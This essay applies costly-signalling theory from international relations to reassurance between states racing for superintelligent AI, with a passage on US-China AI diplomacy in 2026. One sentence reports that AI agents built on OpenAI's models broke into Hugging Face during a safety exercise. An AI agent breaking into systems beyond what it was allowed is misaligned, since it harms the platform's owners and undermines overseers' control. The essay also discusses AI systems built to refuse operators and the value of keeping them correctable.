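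Wasting money does more to make a threat credible than to reassure other states. A government that wastes a billion dollars to back up a threat shows that it cares a lot about the dispute, so it is more likely to fight. If it wastes the same amount to win its neighbors' trust, it shows only that it wants their trust, and the state that wants it most may be the one that plans to abuse it. To reassure them, a state has to give up something that mainly an aggressor would miss.

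### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their threats and commitments costly. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are the penalties that people at home impose on a leader who does not follow through. Cleveland's 1895 message to Congress about Venezuela tied his hands, because he would have looked foolish if Britain had taken the disputed land and he had done nothing. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money or effort at the start, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, tying hands makes war more likely, because a leader may then have to fight if the other side does not give way, but leaders still do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

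Few real signals purely sink costs or purely tie hands. Mobilization is the usual example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that it also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive and so ties the government's hands. When he put both effects into one model, he found that bluffing could be worthwhile, unlike in models with only one of them.

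Quek noticed that Fearon's two types of cost differ in both timing and conditionality. A sunk cost comes at the start whatever the sender does next, while a tied-hands cost comes later and only if the sender breaks its word. Varying the two features separately gives four kinds of cost. The table gives two examples of each, one for a threat or promise of protection and one for a reassurance.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | To show resolve | To reassure |
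|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Destroying missiles |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Staffing and guarding that base for decades | Hosting foreign inspectors for years |
| Tied hands | Later, if the sender breaks its word | Vowing in public to defend the ally | Ratifying a treaty whose breach would bring sanctions |
| Reducible | Now, but the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Moving families out of a danger zone | Converting a tank factory to make tractors |

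Installment costs can be large. Quek estimated that keeping nuclear weapons at one base in Europe costs the United States about $260 million a year, while American defense officials put the special construction needed to hold such weapons at existing airbases at $384 million in total. But a government can stop paying, so its allies and rivals must still predict its intentions to judge whether it will continue.

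Reducible costs may explain why governments constantly send cheap signals that observers should ignore, a practice that puzzled Jervis. He observed in 1970 that many of Kennedy's gestures during the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and did little for the American military position. Quek argues that some cheap gestures make a war less costly to fight. On October 22, 1962, when Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he also said that he had evacuated the families of Americans at the Guantanamo naval base. The evacuation did not help the United States win a war, but it meant that fewer Americans would die in one. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. He also received news that American forces had gone on higher alert and a journalist's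 leak that an intervention was near. Because all three arrived together, nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

In December 2017, Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online. He asked them to imagine that country X had threatened war unless country Z left a disputed territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. Compared with a cost of 0, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable at 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2.

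These results concern threats, and Quek told his respondents the cost as a number. A foreign ministry has to estimate what a signal cost and, if the signal is a reassurance, what it would have cost a state with worse intentions. In an earlier experiment of his, players assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but the players who received it were no more likely to give way.

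### Kydd's answer to the fear of exploitation

A state that wants to reassure a rival may also fear it. A greedy rival may take advantage of a large concession, but the rival may dismiss a small one as something a greedy state would also have offered. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models this problem, which is also central to Kydd's 2005 book on trust. The paper's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

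The arms cut can illustrate a simplified version of his argument. Let the state choose the size of the cut, *x*, where 1 is the full cut from the earlier example. Trust is still worth 10, but only if the rival is a security seeker, since a greedy rival will not cooperate in return. If the rival is greedy, a full cut costs the state another 20 in lost security. With *q* as the chance that the rival is greedy, a security seeker expects to gain 10(1 − *q*) and to pay *x*(4 + 20*q*). A greedy state expects the same gain but pays *x*(15 + 20*q*). The cut separates them if

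$$\frac{10(1-q)}{15+20q} < x < \frac{10(1-q)}{4+20q}$$

A greedy state would also make any cut below the lower limit, and a security seeker would not dare to make one above the upper limit. If the state does not fear its rival, any cut of more than two-thirds of full size works as a signal. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the rival is greedy, the cut has to be between 20 and 36 percent of full size. At 90 percent, the cut has to be between 3 and 4.5 percent.

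In this example, some size of cut always works, however suspicious the state is. Kydd drew a similar conclusion, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe as the side opposed to the offensive realists in the debate over the security dilemma. Skeptics such as Rosato doubt that real governments can choose the size that precisely. A rival may not notice a 4 percent cut among the normal changes in an army's size, and if it does, it may not know whether 4 percent is a lot.

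Kydd's condition also matters. If trust is worth 20 to a greedy state instead of 10, the lower limit doubles. With a 50 percent chance that the rival is greedy, a security seeker would have to cut its arms by at least 40 percent to make a cut that a greedy state wouldn't imitate, but it would accept a cut of at most 36 percent. No cut works, so two peaceful states may go on arming against each other. Arms cuts can therefore build trust between fairly suspicious rivals, but only if trust isn't worth too much more to an aggressor than to a security seeker.

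### Glaser's defensive forces

Glaser's solution is for a state to change the kind of weapons it has, which may let it reassure others without becoming much less safe. In *Realists as Optimists*, he argued that a security seeker can show its motives by choosing forces suited to defense. Mines, fortifications and short-range anti-tank missiles are very useful to a government that wants only to hold its border, but they can't seize a neighbor's territory. In the example, choosing defensive forces might reduce the cost to a security seeker from 4 to 1 while leaving the cost to a greedy state at 15.

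This depends on two conditions that Jervis set out in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. Defensive weapons must look different from offensive ones, and defense must be effective. If striking first wins wars, a security seeker will not give up its offensive weapons to earn its neighbors' trust, because it could then be conquered.

Many weapons serve both attack and defense. An army needs tanks to counterattack as well as to invade, and anti-aircraft missiles protect an advancing column as well as a city. Mines and coastal missiles would do little to help the state with the long coastline against a blockade a thousand miles from its shores. If a state's security depends on distant places, its lack of defensive forces is therefore weak evidence of greed.

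### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987 to 1989

The end of the Cold War is the standard example of successful reassurance. On December 8, 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* calls it the most dramatic nuclear arms reduction treaty of the Cold War. At the signing, Gorbachev hoped the day would be a "watershed" between an era of growing nuclear danger and one of demilitarization (Chekov 2024, *Five Years without the INF Treaty*). Kydd's 2005 book treats the treaty as the first important costly signal that Soviet intentions had changed.

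Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also dropped demands that the treaty cover British and French missiles and that Reagan limit his missile defense program, and he accepted years of inspections on Soviet soil. But the treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and it left Moscow with thousands of long-range warheads that could destroy the same European cities. A greedy Soviet government would have given up little that it needed for a conquest. It might have refused the inspections, but it could well have signed the rest, so the treaty was fairly weak evidence about Soviet motives.

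The troop cuts were more informative. On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in return. He also promised to withdraw assault troops and the units that carried equipment for crossing rivers under fire. Withdrawing these units was the kind of concession Glaser had in mind, because an army needs them to advance to the Rhine but has little use for them if it intends to stay where it is.

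Gorbachev's proposed cuts would still leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, with more than twice as many tanks in Europe as NATO. By a count that NATO had published the month before, the Pact had about 51,500 and NATO about 16,400, and Gorbachev proposed removing 10,000 Soviet tanks from the region. The cuts would make a surprise attack harder but not impossible, and a later government could reverse them.

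In 1989 Gorbachev gave up much more. The last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan in February, and over the following months he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to prevent this. Any Soviet attack on the West would have started from Eastern Europe, so a government that still hoped to dominate the continent would have lost a great deal by letting the region go.

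The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was exhausted. Its economy was in trouble and its armed forces consumed a large share of its output. A greedy government that could no longer afford to compete might also make peace for a while, intending to resume competing once it was stronger. Exhaustion explains the treaty and the tank cuts quite well. It explains the loss of Eastern Europe less well, because the Soviet Union still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany, and a government that planned to return would not willingly give up land it would have to fight for again. The events of 1989 are therefore much better evidence of changed motives than the treaty people usually cite.

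Rosato denies that any of this settled the matter. The last of the five cases in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* covers 1985 to 1990, and he reaches the same conclusion about it as about Britain and the United States. American policy gives him some support. In 1990 George H. W. Bush's administration insisted that a reunited Germany belong to NATO, which weakened the Soviet position while Gorbachev was making his largest concessions.

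But a government that thought the chance of Soviet aggression had dropped from 60 percent to 10 might have done the same. Keeping Germany in NATO was a precaution that required little of Washington, which still signed agreements with Moscow to limit conventional forces in 1990 and strategic weapons in 1991. Rosato is probably right that American leaders never became confident, which undermines any claim that the signals produced certainty. But this is consistent with Kydd's theory, in which a signal succeeds if it raises trust enough for the next agreement. It is harder to say how much the concessions raised trust, because they were only part of what Washington knew about Moscow. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) notes that policymakers have to assess an overwhelming and often conflicting mass of information.

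Rosato's doubts about the future are harder to answer. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Had they succeeded, what his concessions had revealed about his motives would have been of little use for predicting theirs. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models of costly signals assume that a state's type does not change. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, under leaders who had not signed it. A costly signal can reveal what the government sending it wants, but a rival that disarms in response also has to deal with that government's successors.

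### Repression as an index

Treaties and troop withdrawals are meant for foreigners to see, while repression is usually meant for the people at home. *Costly signaling in autocracy* models citizens who would revolt if they expected the ruler to respond with democracy, but would stay at home if they expected violence. The ruler cannot show which he would choose by giving them money, but he can do it through a show of force. Repression is therefore a signal to his own citizens, but it can only be an index for foreigners, since they are not its audience.

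A government has little reason to jail its critics just to mislead foreign observers, so they can usually take the repression as real. They have more reason to doubt a relaxation. When Gorbachev let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in December 1986, he knew that Western governments had been demanding it for years, and a greedy leader in need of Western trade might have done the same. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' domestic choices can shape their international reputations, perhaps as much as their record in foreign policy does. Those reputations can still be wrong about a leader's intentions.

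An index is evidence only about the characteristic it is tied to. Soviet bomb shelters would have shown that Moscow expected a war, but not who would start it. Repression shows that a government wants to stay in power and will hurt its own citizens to do so. A government that wants to rule other countries might well have both traits, but so might one with no interest in anything beyond its borders. To count repression as evidence of greed abroad, an observer needs to know how much more common repression is among greedy states than among security seekers.

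## Whether intentions read today survive a large gain in power

Costly signals and indices are evidence about a government at the time it acts, but in ten or twenty years it may be far stronger and want different things. Gorbachev's withdrawal from Eastern Europe was good evidence of what he wanted in 1989, but it did not help predict whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022.

### How intentions change

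Rosato thinks the optimists are weakest on this question. In the International Security brief, he writes that a government's plans may change because of new leaders, second thoughts, shifts in power, new technology or changes of alliance.

New leaders and new ideas change a government's goals, but power and technology can change its plans even if its goals stay the same. Suppose a government values an island at 10 and expects losses of 15 from a war over it. It has no plan to invade, and a spy who had read every document in its defense ministry would correctly report this. If a new weapon cuts the expected losses to 4, the government will start planning an invasion, though it values the island no more than before.

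American policy in the Western Hemisphere changed partly because American power grew. In 1823 President James Monroe told the European powers to found no more colonies in the Americas, though his navy was too small to stop them. By 1895 the United States had the largest economy in the world, and Secretary of State Richard Olney could tell Britain to accept arbitration of its border dispute with Venezuela. The ambition was much the same, but a British diplomat in 1823 would have been right to report that Washington had no plan to dictate the borders of British colonies.

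An observer can partly foresee this kind of change by asking what a government would do if it could use force with little risk or loss. A government that places no value on the island will leave it alone however weak the defenders become. So the stronger a state is likely to become, the more it matters whether the state is greedy, relative to what it currently plans.

Changes in what a government wants are harder to foresee, but an analyst can allow for them. Suppose she is 90 percent confident today that a state is restrained, and thinks that each year there is a 5 percent chance that something redraws its aims, after which it is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive. Her confidence after *t* years should be

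$$C_t = 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.95^t$$

That is about 0.74 after ten years and 0.64 after twenty. It falls because her evidence is older, even though she has received no bad news.

Confidence that a state is hostile should fall over time in the same way. Under the same assumptions, an analyst who is 90 percent sure that a state is aggressive today should be 64 percent sure that it will be aggressive in twenty years.

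The 5 percent is invented, and history offers only a rough check on it. Someone who thinks China changed its foreign policy aims after Deng Xiaoping took power in 1978, and again after Xi Jinping did in 2012, would count two changes in the 77 years of the People's Republic. At that rate, confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.74 in about twenty years. Kang, Wong and Chan, who think China's aims have stayed the same, would count none.

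The assumption of even odds matters more than the assumed rate of change. If leaders grow more ambitious as their state grows stronger, a state whose aims change might have only a 20 percent chance of ending up restrained. Her confidence would then be about 0.45 after twenty years. Over three years, ordinary change would lower her confidence only from 0.9 to 0.84. But if gaining superintelligent AI also brought a one-time 50 percent chance of new aims, her confidence would drop at once to 0.67, even if those aims were as likely to be restrained as not. For a state about to gain a great deal of power in a few years, the effect of that power on its leaders is a bigger worry than their ordinary turnover.

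### The promise a rising state cannot make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave private information as one reason states fight even though war destroys things the two sides could have shared. On July 18, 1914, for example, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight.

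Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the 1930s to show that private information is not the only cause of war, and that states may fight even when they know each other's intentions. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the top civil servant at the British Foreign Office, was ready to believe that this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but did not want to rush to conclusions. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions and learned more about Hitler from each one, and war became more likely as British uncertainty fell. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

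Fearon's other main answer was the commitment problem: a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit a stronger position later. This can lead a declining state to attack a rising one before the rising state grows stronger. It can also lead states to attack when striking first gives a large advantage, or to fight over something that would strengthen whoever held it, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power drives all three, and can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

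A simplified example shows how. Two states share a region. If they fight today, the declining state wins all of it with a probability of 70 percent, and the fighting destroys a tenth of the region's value. The declining state can therefore expect 63 percent of the value from a war. In ten years its chance of winning will be only 30 percent, so it will have to settle for 27 percent, and the rising state will have no reason to offer more. The rising state sees the danger and offers its rival the entire region for the next ten years. Let *w* be the weight that the declining state gives to those ten years, out of a total of 1 for all time. It prefers peace if

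$$w + 0.27(1-w) > 0.63$$

which requires *w* to be more than 0.49. Below that, the rising state cannot buy peace even by giving up everything it has for ten years. Both states would be better off if it could promise a generous share afterwards as well, but once it is stronger nothing would make it pay. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 70 percent to 60, a *w* of 0.20 would be enough. If its rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, its later share could fall to zero, and *w* would have to be above 0.63.

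Neither state in this example is lying or mistaken about the other, but the example assumes that the rising state will take whatever its strength allows. If the declining state knew that its rival would be content with half the region at any level of strength, it could safely wait. Knowledge of a rival's motives can therefore solve the commitment problem, but only if it covers how the rival would behave with power it has never had and those motives last.

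*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and argues that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of preemptive war. Experts disagree widely about this risk. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, at the high end of the estimates, and Burdette and colleagues, who examined six ways AI could cause a major war, at the low end.

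### Why declining states usually wait

Declining states have often let their rivals grow. Britain did not attack the United States in the 1890s, although its naval ministers could foresee the American rise. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the Georgetown political scientist David Edelstein explains such cases by leaders' time horizons. Cooperating with a rising state brings immediate gains, such as trade or help against another rival, while the threat it may pose is years away and its size is uncertain. Leaders with urgent problems take the gains and put off the threat, which corresponds to a high *w* in the example.

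If Edelstein is right, established powers tend to form their view of a rising state while it has the most to gain from looking harmless, so its good behavior in those years is weak evidence of what it will do later. Restraint would be stronger evidence if the state could have got away with aggression at the time.

AI could shorten the time before power shifts. A government that gives each year 7 percent less weight than the year before puts 52 percent of the total weight on the next ten years, and in the original example it narrowly prefers peace. If the same shift were only two years away, those two years would carry 14 percent, and the government would attack. Nuclear weapons make attacking much less attractive. If a war would destroy 80 percent of what the two states are fighting over, *w*, the weight on the years before the shift, has to be only about 0.09 to keep the peace, so even two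 years would be enough. Much of the disagreement about preventive war over AI is probably about whether a decisive advantage could be large enough to cancel out nuclear deterrence.

### Restraint as a strategy

*Decoding Intentions* (Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, for Georgetown's research center CSET, October 2023) was an early attempt to apply the theory of costly signals to AI. It gives examples of all four kinds of cost. A government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, and sinks costs when it builds expensive test facilities. It takes on installment costs when it accepts years of verification or keeps accounts of the chips in its data centers. Spending on models people can interpret is a reducible cost, because the government recovers some of it later.

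The brief also warns that signals can harm the sender in unexpected ways. American officials who promote "democratic AI" risk offending partners who don't share those values and being accused of hypocrisy. AI companies complicate signaling further because they lead much of the innovation and may want different things from their governments. Most of CSET's examples would help a rival judge whether a government is careful with AI now, but would be much less useful for predicting what it would do if AI made it stronger than everyone else combined.

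In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest, who work at the AI governance research organizations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive advantage to "trample" its rivals, meaning to threaten another country's survival. They argue that showing this would serve the United States' own interest, because a rival that expects to be trampled might attack while it still can. They do not claim that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that wrongly believed it was could still start a war.

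A large gain in American power would create two problems for a rival trying to infer US intentions. The power shift problem is that evidence about how the United States behaves now, while other countries can resist it, may not apply once they can't. Financial penalties would also matter less, since a sum that hurts today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Rivals may expect those aims to change for the worse, because no official has ever had close to that much power.

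#### Why up-front costs fail

Patell and Guest model these problems formally. The United States first sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war, and if it doesn't, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. In an illustration with invented numbers, a preventive war lowers each side's payoff by 10. Using the advantage against the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers the rival's payoff by 100.

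A restrained United States gains 10 by avoiding the war, so it will give up as much as 10 to send a signal that prevents it. An aggressive United States gains 60 by posing as restrained, because it avoids the war and can then dominate its rival, so it will give up as much as 60. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the sender incurs them whatever it does later.

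Gorbachev's arms cuts and withdrawal from Eastern Europe were informative because they would have hurt a Soviet government that still wanted to conquer the continent. But an aggressor who expects to have superintelligent AI in three years would lose little by giving up a few tank divisions. Patell and Guest's result depends on a concession hurting aggressive and peaceful states equally, so one that hurt only an aggressor could still be informative. It would have to limit what the aggressor could do with its AI advantage, though, and few of the concessions governments usually make would do that.

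#### What penalties could add

Tying hands works differently in the model. If the United States faced a penalty of more than 50 for trampling its rival, even an aggressive government would hold back. Both types would send the signal, so the rival would not learn which type it faced, but it would not need to know because neither would trample it. The signal would separate the two types only if an aggressive government preferred fighting at once to holding an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it feared its rival would catch up.

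Penalties that large are hard to find. Americans might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments punish one another by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that no longer needed their cooperation would not care much. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer to be admired rather than feared, but they doubt it would be enough.

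One option is to discourage the use of force through laws that give Congress more say over it. Whether such a law covered a first strike with AI-designed weapons would depend on its wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, but such a strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Escrow would create a material penalty, because the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to avoid this problem, because the United States could house them permanently in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone.

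Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. An amount Congress would approve today might mean little to a government with superintelligent AI, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. A country with a decisive advantage might also take its chips back. But it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking either alone.

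The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result, which shows that even automatic penalties depend on powerful states to enforce them.

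#### Removing the option

Patell and Guest use "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make trampling impossible rather than just discourage it. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for an attack, or that refused to help with one even when their operators ordered it. It could also build weapons that work only in response to aggression or, more simply, missiles that disable themselves when they enter a particular country's airspace. If rivals were sure that the guarantee held, neither the government's motives nor a change of government would matter.

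A rival would have great difficulty being sure that American AI systems would refuse to help develop weapons. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking large numbers of chips inside the United States. AI that helped only with ordinary science might still produce discoveries useful for weapons, and each system might help build a successor without the restriction. A restriction that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

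### Why uncertainty can help

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation governments actually face. In their hardest case, a rival is sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will want to use it. A real rival will doubt all three, and each doubt makes it less willing to start a war.

The same numbers show how much this helps. The rival would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 if it were trampled, so it should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 percent. If the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of abuse is at most 10 percent. If the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if it is possible, it can tolerate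 up to a 40 percent chance of abuse. Modest reassurance could then be enough. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, and then American restraint would have to last only until they did.

Contrary to Rosato's pessimism, uncertainty here makes it easier for rivals to stay at peace. But doubts about whether the advantage is possible, and who will get it, could shrink just as the advantage came close. A 40 percent chance of abuse that was tolerable while the technology was speculative would be far above the limit once it worked. Meanwhile, doubt about aims would probably grow. Even if the rival were certain today that the United States was restrained, a 5 percent yearly chance of redrawn aims would raise the chance of an aggressive United States above 10 percent within five years. Setting up reassurance early and renewing it often therefore makes more sense than waiting until the lead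 is obvious. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy partly as a way to update old assurances, though they regard private assurances as cheap talk.

### If China had the lead

Patell and Guest write about the United States and leave other countries to further research. Most of their analysis would apply to China if it were about to gain a decisive advantage. A Chinese government would promise to use AI peacefully whether or not it meant to dominate the world, and one that did mean to would be willing to give up more to be believed.

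Chinese leaders change less often than American presidents. Xi has led the party since 2012, and China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. Observers who have learned what he wants may therefore be able to rely on that knowledge for longer, but he is 73 and has no public successor. When he goes, foreigners will know little about how the party chose the next leader and perhaps not much about the person. China's aims are therefore less likely to change in most years, but much more likely to change in the year he is replaced. Deng Xiaoping himself raised the possibility of such a change at the United Nations in 1974, saying that if China ever became a superpower and bullied others, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people to overthrow it.

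China would find it harder to make its promises credible through the threat of punishment at home. Its press and legislature do not challenge the leadership, so a leader who broke a promise to foreigners would have only other senior officials to fear, and foreigners could hardly tell how much he feared those officials. The United States has an advantage here, but probably a smaller one than it seems, since Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish this kind of broken promise.

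Escrow and foreclosure guarantees depend much less on a country's political system, because chips in a third country are just as easy to seize from a dictatorship as from a democracy. Verification would be difficult in both China and the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, which makes those models easy to examine but doesn't rule out a secret one. The American military has classified programs, which Patell and Guest suggest opening to more oversight as a signal.

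Both governments would also have to consider what their companies do. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo, the Go program made by the UK-based company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power because Google owned DeepMind. Even if Washington promised restraint, Beijing could judge American intentions by OpenAI's announcements instead.

If neither type of government can easily show that it is restrained, the lack of a convincing signal is weak evidence that a government is aggressive. Observers in Washington correctly note that Beijing has offered no credible guarantee about superintelligent AI, but Washington hasn't offered one either.

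### The signals of 2026

After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two announcements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups.

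The channel is clearly useful for preventing either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. That summer, AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and a similar incident inside a Chinese hospital or power grid could look like an American attack. Neither government wants the other to make that mistake, so even messages that neither side can verify could work here, as they do between ships' captains trying to avoid a collision. CSET gives the example of the direct line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

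So far the channel has required very little sacrifice from either government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff. Passing such rules would be a sacrifice, especially for Trump. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A government that made this sacrifice would show that it takes accidents seriously. It would show almost nothing about what it would do with a decisive advantage, since a government planning to dominate the world would want to avoid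 an accidental war just as much.

The military talks take a small continuing effort, because both sides have to keep sending officers. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in early November, and that other officers discussed safety at sea during the week of the next presidential meeting. These regular meetings are some evidence of intentions, but either side can stop them at any time, as China did with the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

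Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. The gesture may have hurt his pride a little, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks that Beijing needs Trump to stop the export controls from spreading. A Chinese leader would have had that reason to be friendly whatever his aims were.

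The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. For now, a government that did not intend to keep the agreement could have made it just as easily. It also resembles what Joe Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Even if both governments kept to it, a leader who wanted to dominate other countries could do so with a human approving each step.

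That week Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He gave up nothing by saying so, and it was in his interest because China was behind. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd's Epoch Times story *Bessent* (2026). If the quotation is accurate, it is worrying, because Patell and Guest's case for optimism rests partly on rivals doubting that a decisive advantage is possible, and the American president was telling them that it was.

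Neither government has offered commitments that could limit what it did with an advantage, such as putting assets in escrow, accepting limits on its most capable models or letting the other verify what it is building. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. That could eventually help with verification if testers from one country came to examine the other's models, but it is still far from that.

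Trump also told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The assurance is cheap talk, but its condition accurately states the type shift problem. Trump is 80, his party had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and the Constitution requires him to leave office in January 2029. If superintelligent AI arrives after that, the promise will already have expired.

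## How governments have read their rivals

A well-designed signal still fails if the officials it is meant for overlook it or explain it away. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), studied which evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. She compared British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War with American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She and her assistants worked through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and she interviewed former officials. In each case she asked what evidence people cited and when they changed their minds. She did not ask whether they were right, because that would have required knowing what Hitler or the Soviet leaders intended.

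### Leaders and their intelligence services

Yarhi-Milo tested several theories against each other. Many realists think governments infer intentions from military strength, especially from buildups and cuts. Under the theory of costly signals, governments look for costly actions, such as invading a weaker country or accepting an arms treaty with inspections. *US Decision Makers' Perceptions of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter by Yarhi-Milo, explains that she also considered a rival's military doctrine. Her own theory, selective attention, is that leaders trust evidence that is vivid or fits what they already believe, above all their impressions of foreign leaders they have met, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the rival's weapons.

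Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, distrusted Moscow from the start. In early 1978, when Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia expel a Somali army, he decided that the Soviets had a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought they were just exploiting an opportunity. Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention Soviet weapons. Crowe had weighed much the same two explanations of Germany's behavior in 1907.

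Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. Yarhi-Milo thinks he reacted so strongly partly because he felt betrayed by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, with whom he believed he had reached an understanding in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and he still saw the Soviets as opportunists long afterwards.

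American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was expansionist, but they all based their judgments on its military power. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger expected a more aggressive foreign policy. Some of this reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate how strong Soviet forces would become, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

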